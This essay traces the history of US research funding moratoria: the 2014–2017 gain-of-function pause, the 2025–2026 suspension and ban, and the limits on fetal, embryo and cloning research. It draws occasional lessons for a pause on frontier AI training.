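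The pause still could not end, because the board could only advise. *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, reported that staff from the White House science office and the National Security Council led the next stage, in which the agencies had to agree on a policy. Stanley urged them to move as quickly as possible. The White House published its guidance on 9 January 2017, eleven days before President Obama left office. It recommended how departments should review dangerous proposals, but HHS still had to create its own procedure.

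HHS took another eleven months to publish a six-page framework, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, 19 December 2017. The change of administration probably explains some of this last delay, though this is a guess. The earlier delay occurred because the government had promised a thorough review, which took longer than it expected. Throughout, officials could let the work run late without asking for an extension.

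### How much research it stopped

NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and wrote to the investigators. Shea (2014) counted at least 14 institutions among them in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a briefing for Congress. For comparison, the NIH institute that funds most of this work issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. By the end of the pause, NIH's director, Francis Collins, put the total at 21 paused studies, 10 of which had received funding through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

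An exemption rate of nearly half is high for a rule that, as stated, allowed exceptions only for urgently necessary research. Some of the exemptions came early, when the government loosened restrictions on a few studies of MERS and influenza. The most likely explanation for the high rate is that the original definition covered a lot of research that officials had little desire to stop. For instance, adapting MERS to infect mice gives scientists an animal to test treatments on, but it also makes the virus more pathogenic in a mammal.

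The count of 21 leaves out researchers who stopped as a precaution. Ryan Ritterson, who worked for the contractor that assessed the risks, told the board that many had halted work because they feared the pause might apply to them. Stanley worried that the uncertainty had put some young researchers off the field. Neither gave figures, but both effects are plausible when a rule is vague and the same agencies decide on a laboratory's next grant.

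### The risk and benefit assessment

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to do the assessment. Casagrande (2016) presented it to the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* as an eight-month study of accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. The full report was more than a thousand pages long.

The accident analysis traced how a laboratory mishap could let a virus escape containment and infect someone, and how the infection could then spread locally and around the world. Only a small fraction of events at each step lead to the next. Gryphon compared the consequences of the same accident with a modified virus and an unmodified one. Gryphon could not estimate the absolute probability of a pandemic because there was too little data on how often laboratory accidents happen.

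The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) describes the results in detail. Only some modifications raised the risk substantially, by a factor of five to ten or more, while a doubling was probably within the margin of error. For bird flu, the greatest concern was a change that let the virus spread between mammals. For seasonal flu, greater virulence and the ability to evade immunity also mattered. For coronaviruses, greater transmissibility could make an outbreak harder to contain, and a strain that grew better in culture was more likely to infect laboratory staff.

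Gryphon found no modification that greatly increased the risk from pandemic flu, but its comparison was the 1918 strain, which is already so dangerous that researchers can hardly make it much worse. The working group pointed out that the same experiments would have looked riskier with a milder starting strain. A relative figure is also hard to use without a baseline. Doubling a one-in-a-hundred risk of a pandemic would be alarming, even though a tenfold increase in a one-in-a-billion risk may be acceptable.

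Gryphon judged that insiders with access to the viruses were the most probable threat of deliberate misuse. It thought publishing future gain-of-function results would add little danger, largely because most of the useful information was already public.

The benefits analysis identified some questions that only gain-of-function experiments could answer, but did not estimate the likelihood or size of any benefit. The working group thought this might be the best anyone could do with the available information, though it complained that it was hard to judge whether the benefits justified the risks when Gryphon had not expressed them in comparable terms.

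Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and prominent critic of the research, thought absolute estimates were possible and had shown the board one in October 2014. He took a 0.2% chance per year of an infection in a high-containment laboratory and a 5% to 60% chance that such an infection would spread. Multiplied together, these give a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. To estimate the deaths, he multiplied three numbers:

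share of people infected (24% to 38%) × share of those who die (1% to 60%) × world population (7 billion)

This comes to about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, although the minutes give a much lower range of 2 million to 140 million. Even Lipsitch's lowest inputs imply about 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The calculation assumes the modified virus would spread among people about as well as ordinary flu. Lipsitch accepted that vaccination and better containment would reduce the probability.

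Daniel Perez, a virologist at the University of Maryland, objected that nobody had died because of a laboratory release of influenza. But Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, had told the same meeting that the H1N1 flu of the late 1970s came from a laboratory. That flu's origin is still uncertain, and it may have come from a vaccine trial instead, so a claim that the risk was purely theoretical was too strong.

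### The board's recommendations and the new framework

The board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed more oversight. It defined this subset as work reasonably expected to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. The pause had covered work likely to increase either transmissibility or pathogenicity in any mammal, so the new definition was much narrower in this respect, but it could apply to any pathogen. The working group gave the example of making plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics and more likely to infect the lungs.

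Proposals of this kind would need an extra review before funding. The board set out eight principles for that review. Among other things, the research had to have scientific merit, its potential benefits had to justify its risks, there had to be no equally effective but safer way to answer the question, and the pathogen had to be one that could plausibly arise in nature. The board accepted that some experiments should never take place, but it preferred to judge proposals individually rather than list banned experiments. It also wanted oversight to cover privately funded work in the United States and by American companies abroad.

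HHS adopted most of this approach. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) describes the resulting framework. NIH first has a proposal reviewed for scientific merit. If officials want to fund it, they check whether it could create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", a pathogen that meets the board's definition because someone has increased its transmissibility or virulence. If it could, a multidisciplinary HHS panel evaluates the proposal before NIH decides whether to fund it. HHS's eight criteria largely follow the board's principles.

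The framework applied only to research that HHS might fund, so it did not cover privately funded work. It also partly continued existing practice. HHS had reviewed certain H5N1 proposals in a similar way since 2013, and Collins said the new policy was "just a way of regularizing the process" that NIH had used for exemptions during the pause.

### Objections from both sides

Scientists who wanted the research to continue complained most urgently about the pause's effects on vaccine development and surveillance. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, whose hospital in Memphis helped the World Health Organization track influenza, warned that the pause covered "vaccine escape" studies of how a virus gets around immunity. She said vaccine developers needed these studies, and feared that surveillance would stop while laboratories waited to hear whether they could continue. Bill Sheridan, of the drug company BioCryst,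 made a similar point about antiviral drugs, which developers test by deliberately producing resistant viruses.

Hebbeler answered that the White House knew the pause had drawbacks and so had provided exceptions. HHS stated in November that surveillance should continue unless researchers were making the viruses more dangerous. This was a reasonable reply about surveillance, but it came a month after the funding had stopped and did not settle the question of vaccine escape. The working group later judged that the immune-evasion studies commonly used to choose vaccine strains posed no significant risk, which supports part of Schultz-Cherry's complaint. But Rocco Casagrande, who had led Gryphon's assessment, told the board that its draft did not fit well with his findings on immune evasion, so a blanket exemption for vaccine-related work would have been too broad.

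Critics of the research thought the pause was too narrow because it did not bind private or foreign funders. Lipsitch wanted it extended to privately funded experiments. Shea listed a move to countries with looser rules as a possible consequence, although there seems to be little evidence on how much research moved. The objection is strongest when other funders are ready to step in. HHS paid for most of the federally funded research of this kind, and it also funded laboratories abroad. Fouchier, in Rotterdam, had to put approved bird-flu projects on hold and was still hoping to resubmit them when the pause ended, so at least some of his work had not moved to other funders.

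The deliberation was fairly open. The board held public meetings, invited comments and changed its draft in response to them. The main complaint was that there was too little time to comment, even though the process ran late. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, wrote that he had less than a month before the January meeting to respond to the thousand-page assessment, so he limited himself to the chapter on laboratory accidents.

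The later reviews were harder for outsiders to follow. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the extra review but criticised the lack of detail on how HHS would weigh risks and benefits. He would have kept the moratorium until there was evidence that the framework worked. He also objected to the framework's exemption for surveillance, because a dangerous new strain is no safer when it is created for that purpose.

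Lipsitch found a loophole in the requirement that no safer method be available. If a scientist asks whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment will answer the question, so the proposal will always meet the requirement. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that HHS required the risks to be "justified" without explicitly requiring the benefits to outweigh them.

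Experience under the framework gave these critics some support. HHS conducted its first two reviews behind closed doors, although the White House had encouraged transparency. In February 2022 the government asked the board to look at the policy again. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research, reported in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* that the board's preliminary findings included wide gaps in oversight and privately funded work that went largely unseen. The board endorsed tighter reviews in January 2023 (CIDRAP, *Biosecurity advisers endorse tighter pathogen research reviews and recommendations*). In 2025 a new presidential order stopped funding again.

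## The US suspension and ban on dangerous gain-of-function funding, 2025 to 2026

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House had written a new policy. The policy was due in 120 days but took 441. It permanently bans federal funding for the most dangerous work and keeps suspended projects on hold until agencies have built a new review system.

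### The order and the suspension

Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, covers research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or immunity, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. The 2014 pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, so the new suspension could affect far more laboratories.

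The order also displaced a Biden administration policy that was due to take effect the next day. Research institutions had already prepared for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

NIH stopped accepting applications for the research two days after the order. In June it also suspended existing awards, whereas in 2014 it had only asked grant holders to stop. The June notice, quoted on a University of Maine compliance page, ended all support for dangerous projects run by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight. Grant holders had less than two weeks to report any other work that met the definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

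The suspension would last "at least until" the White House completed the new policy, and it had no expiry date. Agency heads could make exceptions but had to report each one to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), who was responsible for writing the policy.

### The overrun

The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a policy. For *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, Britschgi (2025) spoke to Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH until it let him go that August. Nickels saw no practical reason for the delay. He said officials had argued about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. Britschgi suggests that writing the administration's AI policy, which OSTP was doing at the same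 time, may also have distracted the people in charge.

The resulting policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, 321 days after the deadline. The White House released it on 28 July. Relative to the time planned, the overrun was about as large as that of the 2014 pause, although the 2025 order required no commissioned risk assessment or public meetings.

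The suspension continued after the policy was completed. The policy keeps it in force until agencies have issued guidance and the new review mechanisms exist, so any delay by the agencies prolongs it. The original order allowed for this by suspending funding "at least until" the policy was complete.

| Task | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 2 September 2025 | Dated 20 July 2026 |
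| Strategy for research without federal funding | 1 November 2025 | Apparently unfinished in July 2026 |
| Independent review body | 18 October 2026 | No known announcement |
| Guidance to research institutions | 17 November 2026 | No known publication |
| Guidance specific to each agency | 16 January 2027 | No known publication |

The last two deadlines are hard to reconcile. The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but its implementation section gives them 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. These may be two separate documents, though NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, mentions only the 120 days. The notice also describes the end of the suspension in two ways. It says that the projects NIH has flagged stay paused until NIH's own requirements are in place, but also that the suspension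 ends once "departments and agencies" have issued their guidance. The second condition could mean that one slow department delays everyone else's research.

It is unclear whether the agencies met the autumn deadlines. The notice of 28 July is the latest known step towards lifting the suspension, although guidance may have appeared late in the year. The draft biosafety policy that NIH published in August is a separate reform. If the suspension was still in force at the start of December 2026, it had lasted almost 19 months.

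### Two tiers of research

The policy bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The ban has no sunset clause. OSTP must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban continues unless OSTP changes it.

A second tier covers "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which might produce one of the outcomes but is not clearly within the ban. The policy defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgement of relevant experts, so it excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Agencies can fund this research after an independent review. The policy does not quantify a "non-trivial" or a "substantial" chance, so the reviewers will have to decide the boundary between them.

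Suppose a team wants to expose tuberculosis bacteria to a new drug to learn which mutations make them resistant. The team is deliberately seeking resistance to a useful treatment, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the government can fund the experiment then depends on whether the resistant bacteria could do serious enough harm. One example of such harm in the policy is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but the policy also mentions trade losses and effects on tourism, hunting and fishing.

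For second-tier research, the lead scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution first write a short analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the scientist and committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, which must include any changes to the experiment needed to keep it out of the banned tier. The agency sends both to a single government-wide review body. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", but the project has to wait if it takes longer. The agency then decides. Agencies can ask for a review within 30 days in a declared health or agricultural emergency, or when the research is critical to national security.

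The review body has a narrower job than the HHS panel created in 2017. That panel could support the creation of a more dangerous pathogen if the benefits justified the risks, whereas the new body must ensure that a project will not produce one. A footnote to the definition of banned research makes the ban less absolute, because it says that benefits for medical countermeasures (such as vaccines and drugs) should be weighed against the possible harm.

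The new "independent third-party review body" is also less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, and government officials can sit on it, although members must have no conflicts of interest. Britschgi reports that oversight fully outside the funding departments would require an act of Congress.

### Declarations, audits and penalties

The system relies heavily on scientists to classify their own work. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must attest in writing whether the proposal meets either definition. An official at the institution then certifies that the application is truthful. If a funded project unexpectedly enters the banned tier, the researcher must stop work and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

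The review body may audit up to 25% of negative declarations each year, in which researchers declare that their work falls in neither tier. At the maximum rate, a false declaration would have a one-in-four chance of being audited. But the policy sets no minimum, so a body with too few staff could audit none.

An institution that violates the policy can lose its current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count as the employer's. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a false certification could also expose an institution to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue those who obtain public money dishonestly.

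A university therefore has a strong reason to declare borderline research or avoid it altogether. Declaring a harmless project means some paperwork and perhaps a few months' delay, but if a dangerous project goes undeclared, the whole university could lose its federal life-science funding. This discourages deliberate evasion but also makes vague definitions more harmful.

### Mirror organisms, computer models and private money

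A footnote to the policy adds the creation of mirror organisms to the list of dangerous outcomes. These organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, and some scientists fear that natural immune systems would fail to recognise them. The government has therefore barred funding for something no laboratory can yet do. A moratorium on AI training runs larger than any so far would also restrict something nobody has yet done.

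The policy also largely exempts purely computational research, even when it aims to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. An agency could still fund an AI model that designs viruses, but it could not pay a laboratory to make the dangerous ones. OSTP will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy stops short of banning AI in hazardous biological projects. The exemption makes sense for preventing accidents, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but not for a moratorium on frontier training, where the computation itself produces the system that people fear.

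The third choice is how to treat privately funded research. According to the policy's first footnote, "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such research by American entities. The 2025 order had set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding, including a proposal for any legislation needed. The policy, issued more than eight months after that deadline, says only that a working group will explore the options.

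In the meantime the government has some indirect influence. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must check all their life-science research and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects that others fund. Institutions with no federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, and not doing so may affect their chances of future grants and contracts. A public-funding rule can therefore give the government information about private work that it has no power to prohibit. The government has the least influence over organisations that neither receive nor want public money.

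### What the suspension stopped

In July 2025 NIH announced it was suspending funding for 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The report also says NIH halted some antibody studies that had no direct connection to making a pathogen more dangerous. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is usually treatable, so it was an odd main target for a measure the administration had promoted as protection against pandemics.

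Almost no virology projects were on the list. Richard Ebright, who had criticised the 2017 framework as too weak, told Britschgi that NIH's virology officers had "nullified" the order by failing to report the projects they managed. He said dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and continued. Ebright offered no direct evidence of the officers' motives, and they may have read the definition differently. Either way, an order with a very broad definition had stopped research that even critics of gain-of-function work considered low-risk, while apparently missing much of the research they wanted to stop.

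The 40 projects, nearly twice as many as the earlier pause had stopped, were still suspended when the new policy came out. There seems to be no public count of exemptions from the 2025 suspension, or of researchers who changed their plans to avoid it.

### Breadth, vagueness and the replies

Scientists had complained about the wording since the original order. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter controls, gave the order cautious support. He was less sure about the policy that followed. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

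The American Society for Microbiology objected that stopping such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better facilities would reduce the risk of accidents but do little to prevent the publication of dangerous methods or deliberate harm by an insider.

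The government responds that the policy replaces several complex and subjective rules with "a single, clear standard". ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, adds that the policy is not intended to impede basic research and does not prohibit essential medical products. There is now one standard, but it is hard to call clear because the line between the tiers depends on undefined probabilities. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends that agencies adopt objective, defined criteria for dangerous research, which suggests that the policy does not already supply them.

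Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, offers a better defence of the breadth in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He argues that no list can anticipate everything biologists might do, so case-by-case review of the grey zone is a strength. The short list of viruses in the 2014 pause supports his argument. But case-by-case review needs reviewers, and the government suspended the grey-zone projects more than a year before the review body was due to exist.

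Wain-Hobson also answered two critics, Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, who had argued in the Baltimore Sun that the country needs gain-of-function research to fight pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm*, he accuses them of confusing ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and asks for one example of the dangerous kind leading to a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. This is a fair challenge to sweeping claims about benefits, but the policy's list of outcomes includes drug resistance, so it could cover the antiviral-drug tests that BioCryst worried about during the earlier pause. Whether those tests count as dangerous depends on how reviewers interpret "significant negative societal consequences", a phrase the scientists worry is too vague.

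## US limits on funding fetal and embryo research since 1974

For most of the past half-century, the US government has refused to fund at least some research on human fetuses or embryos, while federal law has left privately funded research alone. These limits came mainly from a moral objection, which no risk assessment could settle, whereas the gain-of-function pauses were mainly about accidents and misuse. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 history for a presidential commission, Cook-Deegan warned that "moratorium" sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Several of the measures below fit that description, but the first ended on schedule, or nearly so.

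### The 1974 moratorium on fetal research

In the early 1970s the American press reported on Scandinavian experiments with tissue from aborted fetuses, and then revealed that NIH was supporting some fetal research too. Street protests followed in Washington, organised in part by Eunice Kennedy Shriver, whose brother, Senator Edward Kennedy, was promoting a bill to create a national commission on research ethics.

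Congress passed the *National Research Act*, which President Nixon signed on 12 July 1974. Section 213 barred the secretary of health, education and welfare from conducting or supporting research on a living human fetus, before or after an abortion, unless the research was meant to help that fetus survive. The bar lasted until the commission created by the act had made its recommendations on fetal research. The commission had four months to make them, starting on the first day of the month after all eleven members had taken office.

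The secretary was supposed to appoint the commission's members within 60 days, but they took office only in December. That made their report due at the end of April 1975, and they delivered it three weeks late, on 21 May. The statutory moratorium had lasted just over ten months. The secretary could have prolonged it by leaving a seat on the commission empty, because the four months allowed for the report did not begin until every seat was filled.

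Under the 1974 Act, the moratorium ended when a report was delivered, whatever the report recommended. The secretary then had 60 days to publish the recommendations and another 180 to decide whether to follow them, with written reasons for any refusal, but the moratorium did not depend on these steps. By contrast, the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding lasted until the government had agreed on a new policy.

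Federal funding did not restart in May, however, because the department had declared its own moratorium in August 1974. It lifted that moratorium on 8 August 1975, when it published new rules for fetal research. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1975), which contains the rules, confirms both dates. The extra eleven-week wait was probably reasonable, since it meant the rules were in place before the grants resumed.

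The commission succeeded partly because it began by listing the fetal research already under way. Michael Yesley, its executive director, later recalled that the two sides had seemed too far apart for any recommendation to satisfy most of the people involved. The members settled on the principle that researchers should treat a fetus intended for abortion no differently from one intended for birth. They would allow research that was meant to benefit the fetus or posed only minimal risk to it.

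The department adopted most of the commission's recommendations but made an exception for research on new ways to keep very premature babies alive. The commission had advised against any procedure that would alter how long a nonviable fetus lived outside the womb. The secretary permitted such procedures in this research because similar work had already helped doctors save smaller and smaller infants.

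### The ethics board that ceased to exist

The rules of August 1975 also covered in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The commission had made no recommendation on IVF, so the department kept its own proposal, which was to fund no IVF research until an Ethical Advisory Board had reviewed the application and advised on whether it was ethically acceptable. In principle, the secretary could have funded a project against the board's advice, but could not fund one unless a board existed to review it.

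The department had no Ethics Advisory Board for the first two or three years of the rule, and accounts differ on whether the board started work in 1977 or 1978. By then the rule had had a large effect. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported that, without federal grants, American experimentation had "virtually ceased". The first baby conceived by IVF, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978.

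The Ethics Advisory Board held hearings around the country and published its conclusions in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* on 4 May 1979. It found some IVF research ethically acceptable and recommended changing the regulations to accommodate it. No secretary ever accepted the recommendation. Pierre Soupart, a Vanderbilt University researcher whose grant application had gone to the board, died in 1981 without receiving the money.

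In 1980 the department diverted the board's budget to a new presidential commission on bioethics, and the board ceased to exist. The rule requiring its advice stayed in force, so leaving the board unappointed was enough to block IVF funding, and nobody had to announce or defend a ban. Cook-Deegan thinks successive health secretaries usually avoided the question to spare the president a controversy. Otis Bowen, secretary under President Reagan, meant to charter a new board but left office just before signing the papers.

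Private clinics went ahead with IVF research, paying for it with patients' fees and donations. The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981 at a privately funded clinic in Norfolk, Virginia. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the lack of federal funding had removed the government's most direct means of influencing embryo research and infertility treatment. By keeping public money out of IVF research, its opponents had also given up a chance to set conditions on it.

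Congress abolished the requirement in the NIH Revitalization Act of June 1993, after nearly 18 years, about 15 of them without a board. According to BioWorld, NIH began receiving applications for research on embryos and IVF that summer.

Two other moratoria of the 1980s depended on advisory bodies. In 1985 Congress restricted fetal research again, pending comment from a new congressional bioethics committee. The committee lost its funding in 1989 without reporting, and by Cook-Deegan's account the moratorium became a ban that lasted until 1993. In 1988 Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, stopped funding for transplants of fetal tissue into patients until a panel had answered ten questions. The panel favoured funding, but the secretary of health and human services rejected its advice and kept the moratorium.

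President Clinton ordered an end to the tissue moratorium in January 1993. Later that year Congress prohibited executive officials from imposing another ban on funding this research. Unlike the tissue moratorium, the 1974 moratorium came with a deadline for the commission, and Congress gave the secretary no power to extend the halt by disagreeing with the commission.

### The Dickey-Wicker rider

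NIH now had the authority to fund embryo research but moved cautiously. In 1994 a panel of advisers proposed guidelines that would have let researchers create embryos for some studies. On 2 December Clinton ruled out federal money for creating them and left the panel's other recommendations open. Republicans had just won control of Congress, and an appropriations rider named after two of them, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, then blocked funding for most of the remaining research.

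Congress first enacted the Dickey-Wicker rider in January 1996 and has renewed it every year since. It bars NIH from funding "the creation of a human embryo or embryos for research purposes" or research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death" greater than the government allows for fetuses.

The rider's yearly expiry has not worked as a yearly review. When Congress cannot agree on a new spending law, it usually passes a stopgap that continues the old law's conditions, including the rider. Cook-Deegan judged that the embryo and fetal bans were temporary only because of the way Congress funds NIH, and that the people who wrote them meant them to be permanent. He also noted the problems caused by arguing over the bans so often. In the floor debates, supporters of the ban alluded to Nazi atrocities and opponents to the Flat Earth Society.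 The dispute was one reason Congress failed two years in a row to pass a separate spending bill for the departments of health, labour and education.

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin, funded by the biotechnology company Geron, isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Extracting them destroys the embryo, but the cells then multiply in the laboratory, and researchers elsewhere can work for years on the resulting "line" without using another embryo. The funding ban's wording now mattered because it did not specify whether research on the cells counted as research in which embryos are destroyed. Three administrations took different positions on what to fund.

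| Date | Decision | Stem-cell lines eligible for federal research money |
|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | Harriet Rabb, the health department's general counsel, advises that stem cells are not embryos | Any line derived without federal money; NIH issued guidelines in 2000 but made no grants before Clinton left office |
| August 2001 | President Bush announces his policy | Only lines that already existed |
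| March 2009 | President Obama revokes Bush's policy | Later lines too, if they met NIH's ethical rules |

Throughout, the rider barred federal money for extracting the cells. The disagreement was only about what researchers could do with them afterwards.

Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, challenged the 2009 change in *Sherley v. Sebelius*. They had standing to sue because the policy gave them more competitors for NIH grants. On 23 August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that research on embryonic stem cells could not be separated from the destruction of the embryos they came from, and he ordered NIH to stop funding the research. An appeals court suspended his order 17 days later. In April 2011 it ruled, by two votes to one, that the government would probably win. The majority noted that the rider uses the present tense for embryos that "are"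 destroyed, and that Congress had kept renewing it while knowing that NIH funded work on the cells. The government won on the merits that July and again on appeal in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013.

The appeals court treated the yearly renewals as support for the narrower reading. With enough votes, legislators who thought NIH was evading the rider could have changed its wording in any year.

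A halt on funding frontier AI training would raise the same question of interpretation. A company might train a model above the compute threshold with its own money, and a university might then request a grant to adapt the model for medicine or to test it for dangerous abilities. The training would already be over, as the destruction of the embryo was, but the grant would make the model more useful and perhaps encourage the next training run. Rabb's reasoning would allow the grant. If legislators want to prevent such grants, or to allow only the safety tests, they should say so in the rule, because otherwise judges may spend years deciding what they meant.

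### The 1997 proposal for a cloning ban with a sunset clause

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult sheep's cell. They had used somatic cell nuclear transfer, which puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. Within days, President Clinton barred federal funding for any attempt to clone a human being this way and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to consider the legal and ethical issues.

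The commission's June 1997 report, in the chapter *Recommendations of the Commission*, supports continuing Clinton's funding moratorium and asking private laboratories to comply voluntarily. The commission also wanted Congress to ban anyone, publicly funded or not, from trying to create a child by this technique. That ban would have been a development moratorium, with the funding halt as a stopgap until the law passed.

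The proposed ban would have expired after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, an "appropriate oversight body" would have had to report on the state of the technology and on the ethical and social issues as the public then understood them. The commission said its members agreed that cloning was not yet safe enough to try on people, but disagreed about whether it would be wrong if it became safe. A few years would allow time for more animal experiments and public debate. The commission also wanted the law not to restrict the cloning of animals, cells and DNA.

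Clinton proposed a bill on 9 June. A draft from the White House Domestic Policy Council gave the commission four and a half years to report to the president on whether to continue the ban, which would expire after five. The draft also authorised the commission to continue for five years, so that it would still exist when the report was due. This was a sensible precaution, because the Ethics Advisory Board had lapsed before anyone could use its advice. Congress did not pass the bill, and the commission's charter ran out in October 2001, a few months before the report would have been due if the bill had become law in 1997.

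The sunset clause annoyed people who wanted a permanent ban. The campaign group now called the ETC Group objected that "a five year ban is no ban at all." It predicted that the ban would calm the public and then expire at about the time companies were ready to sell cloning, leaving the decision to a different president and Congress. That is a fair concern about any sunset clause whose length suits the industry. But a ban passed in 1997 would have expired in 2002, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned child.

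Congress never enacted a federal ban on human cloning. Few members defended cloning babies, but they disagreed on whether to outlaw cloning embryos for research as well. In February 1998 the Senate voted 54 to 42 against advancing a Republican bill that covered both. The House passed similar bills in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not vote on either. A sunset clause could help resolve a dispute over how long a ban should last, but not this one over what it should cover.

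### Paying for what others think is wrong

Many opponents of embryo research believe that an embryo has the moral status of a human being and that destroying one for its cells is therefore a grave wrong. If they cannot persuade a majority to prohibit the research, they can still object to paying for it. Their objection, called the complicity argument, is that a person who knowingly pays for an act bears some responsibility for it. Taxpayers, unlike investors and donors, cannot take their money elsewhere. Opponents conclude that when many citizens think a lawful practice is gravely wrong, the government should leave it to people who are willing to pay for it.

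The National Research Act already protected people more directly involved than taxpayers. Under Section 214, nobody has to take part in research funded by the health department if doing so would violate their religious beliefs or moral convictions. A similar exemption for individual taxpayers is impractical because the government pools their money, so it can spare objectors only by withholding funding from everyone.

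The patients who might benefit from fetal and embryo research are also citizens, as are the taxpayers who want to fund it. In his 1993 memorandum on fetal tissue, printed in the U.S. Code's *Fetal research* (2016), Clinton blamed the moratorium for holding back possible treatments for Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and leukaemia. A taxpayer with Parkinson's may think it gravely wrong to discard embryos from fertility clinics when they could help to find a cure.

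A defender of the funding ban could reply that the burdens differ in kind, because the patient only loses a subsidy, whereas the objector would have to help pay for what she regards as killing. This has some force, but the patient cannot buy a treatment that nobody has developed, and where NIH is the main funder, a ban may determine whether the treatment comes in time. Unless the argument has some limit, it would also exempt pacifists from paying for the army. It is more convincing as a reason for legislators to give weight to a deep and widespread objection than as a reason to give the objectors a veto.

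The complicity argument also explains why Bush chose a cut-off date. If federal grants could pay for work on any privately derived stem cell line, laboratories would have a reason to destroy more embryos to supply grant holders. Limiting grants to lines that already existed removed that incentive. The date was scientifically arbitrary, as critics said, but it followed from the moral reasoning. Some opponents of embryo research still thought the policy too permissive because it allowed research to benefit from a past wrong.

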